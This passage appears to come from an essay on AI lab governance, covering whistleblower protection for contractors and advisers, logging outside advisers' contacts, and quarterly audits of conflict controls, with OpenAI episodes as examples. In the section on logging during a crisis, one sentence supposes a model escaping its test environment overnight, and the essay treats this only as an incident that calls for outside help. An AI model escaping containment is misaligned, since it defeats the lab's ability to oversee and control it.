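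Neither law protects reports to private safety groups or the press, as Charlie Bullock of LawAI explained after OpenAI's firings. He thinks the laws probably shouldn't protect such reports, but said the lack of legal protection doesn't make the firings right.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a Senate proposal that would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and lower the threshold for protection to a "substantial and specific" danger. The proposal was introduced in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The paper also describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An adviser's confidentiality promise should say that she may still report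 dangers to the authorities.

### Which rules reach an unpaid adviser

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Effect on someone like Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule on investor access, as Altman described it | Certain investors with continuing access to confidential information | None, unless she acts for such an investor |
| The California and Delaware agreements | OpenAI, its boards and its directors | None directly, though OpenAI could extend its conflict policies to her |
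| SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers, with the most protection for those in safety roles | No protection if she reports a danger, though covered employees can report one that she helps to cause |
| Section 1102.5 | Employees | No protection |
| The Senate proposal | Employees and contractors | Possible protection if she counts as a contractor |
| A written role with a confidentiality promise | Whoever signs it | Binds her directly |

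The adviser's own agreement does most of the work, and it exists only if the lab asks for it.

### Whether logging drives advice out of sight

Executives may object that people speak less freely when someone keeps a record, and that those with something to hide will stop using channels the lab can see. This is partly right. An outside scientist may not want a lawyer to find her blunt opinion of a model in a file, so the log should record that she discussed the model's safety on 3 May but not what she thought of it. One-off technical questions that involve no confidential information need no entry.

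A logging rule won't stop a determined person from using a private telephone, but it makes an unrecorded call a breach that the board can ask about and punish. Without the rule, a missing record isn't evidence of wrongdoing, because nobody had to keep one.

Contacts with outside advisers are harder to log during a crisis. If a model escapes its test environment at night, an engineer should call whichever outside expert can help and log the call the next day. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so next-day logging is not an unusual burden.

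The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 shows that these controls can also fail when executives are in conflict with the board. Altman had already lost his post when he discussed new directors with Microsoft, so a rule for OpenAI's employees might not have covered him. It would have covered Murati, the interim chief executive, but she was trying to reverse the board's decision and might not have told the directors she was asking Microsoft for help. When the people who keep the log are in conflict with the directors who read it, the directors need their own lawyer and should ask the outside company directly what it has discussed and with whom.

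### Checking that the controls work

A complete set of forms can reassure directors without showing that anyone follows the rules. Every quarter, someone who doesn't report to the chief executive should check whether people are following the rules and give the results to a committee of independent directors.

The reviewer can run some tests in minutes, such as trying a former adviser's login, or sending each adviser a copy of her entry and asking what is missing. If a lab with dozens of investors and suppliers goes a year without a recusal, people probably aren't declaring conflicts.

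A better test is to pick one important decision or surprise and work backwards from it. Suppose the reviewer had picked the supplier's 14 April price rise and asked who outside the lab had seen the chip forecast. A search of the lab's email would have found the 8 March message to Ruth. Even if the search had taken a week, the lab would have had seven weeks to end her access before the call on 9 June.
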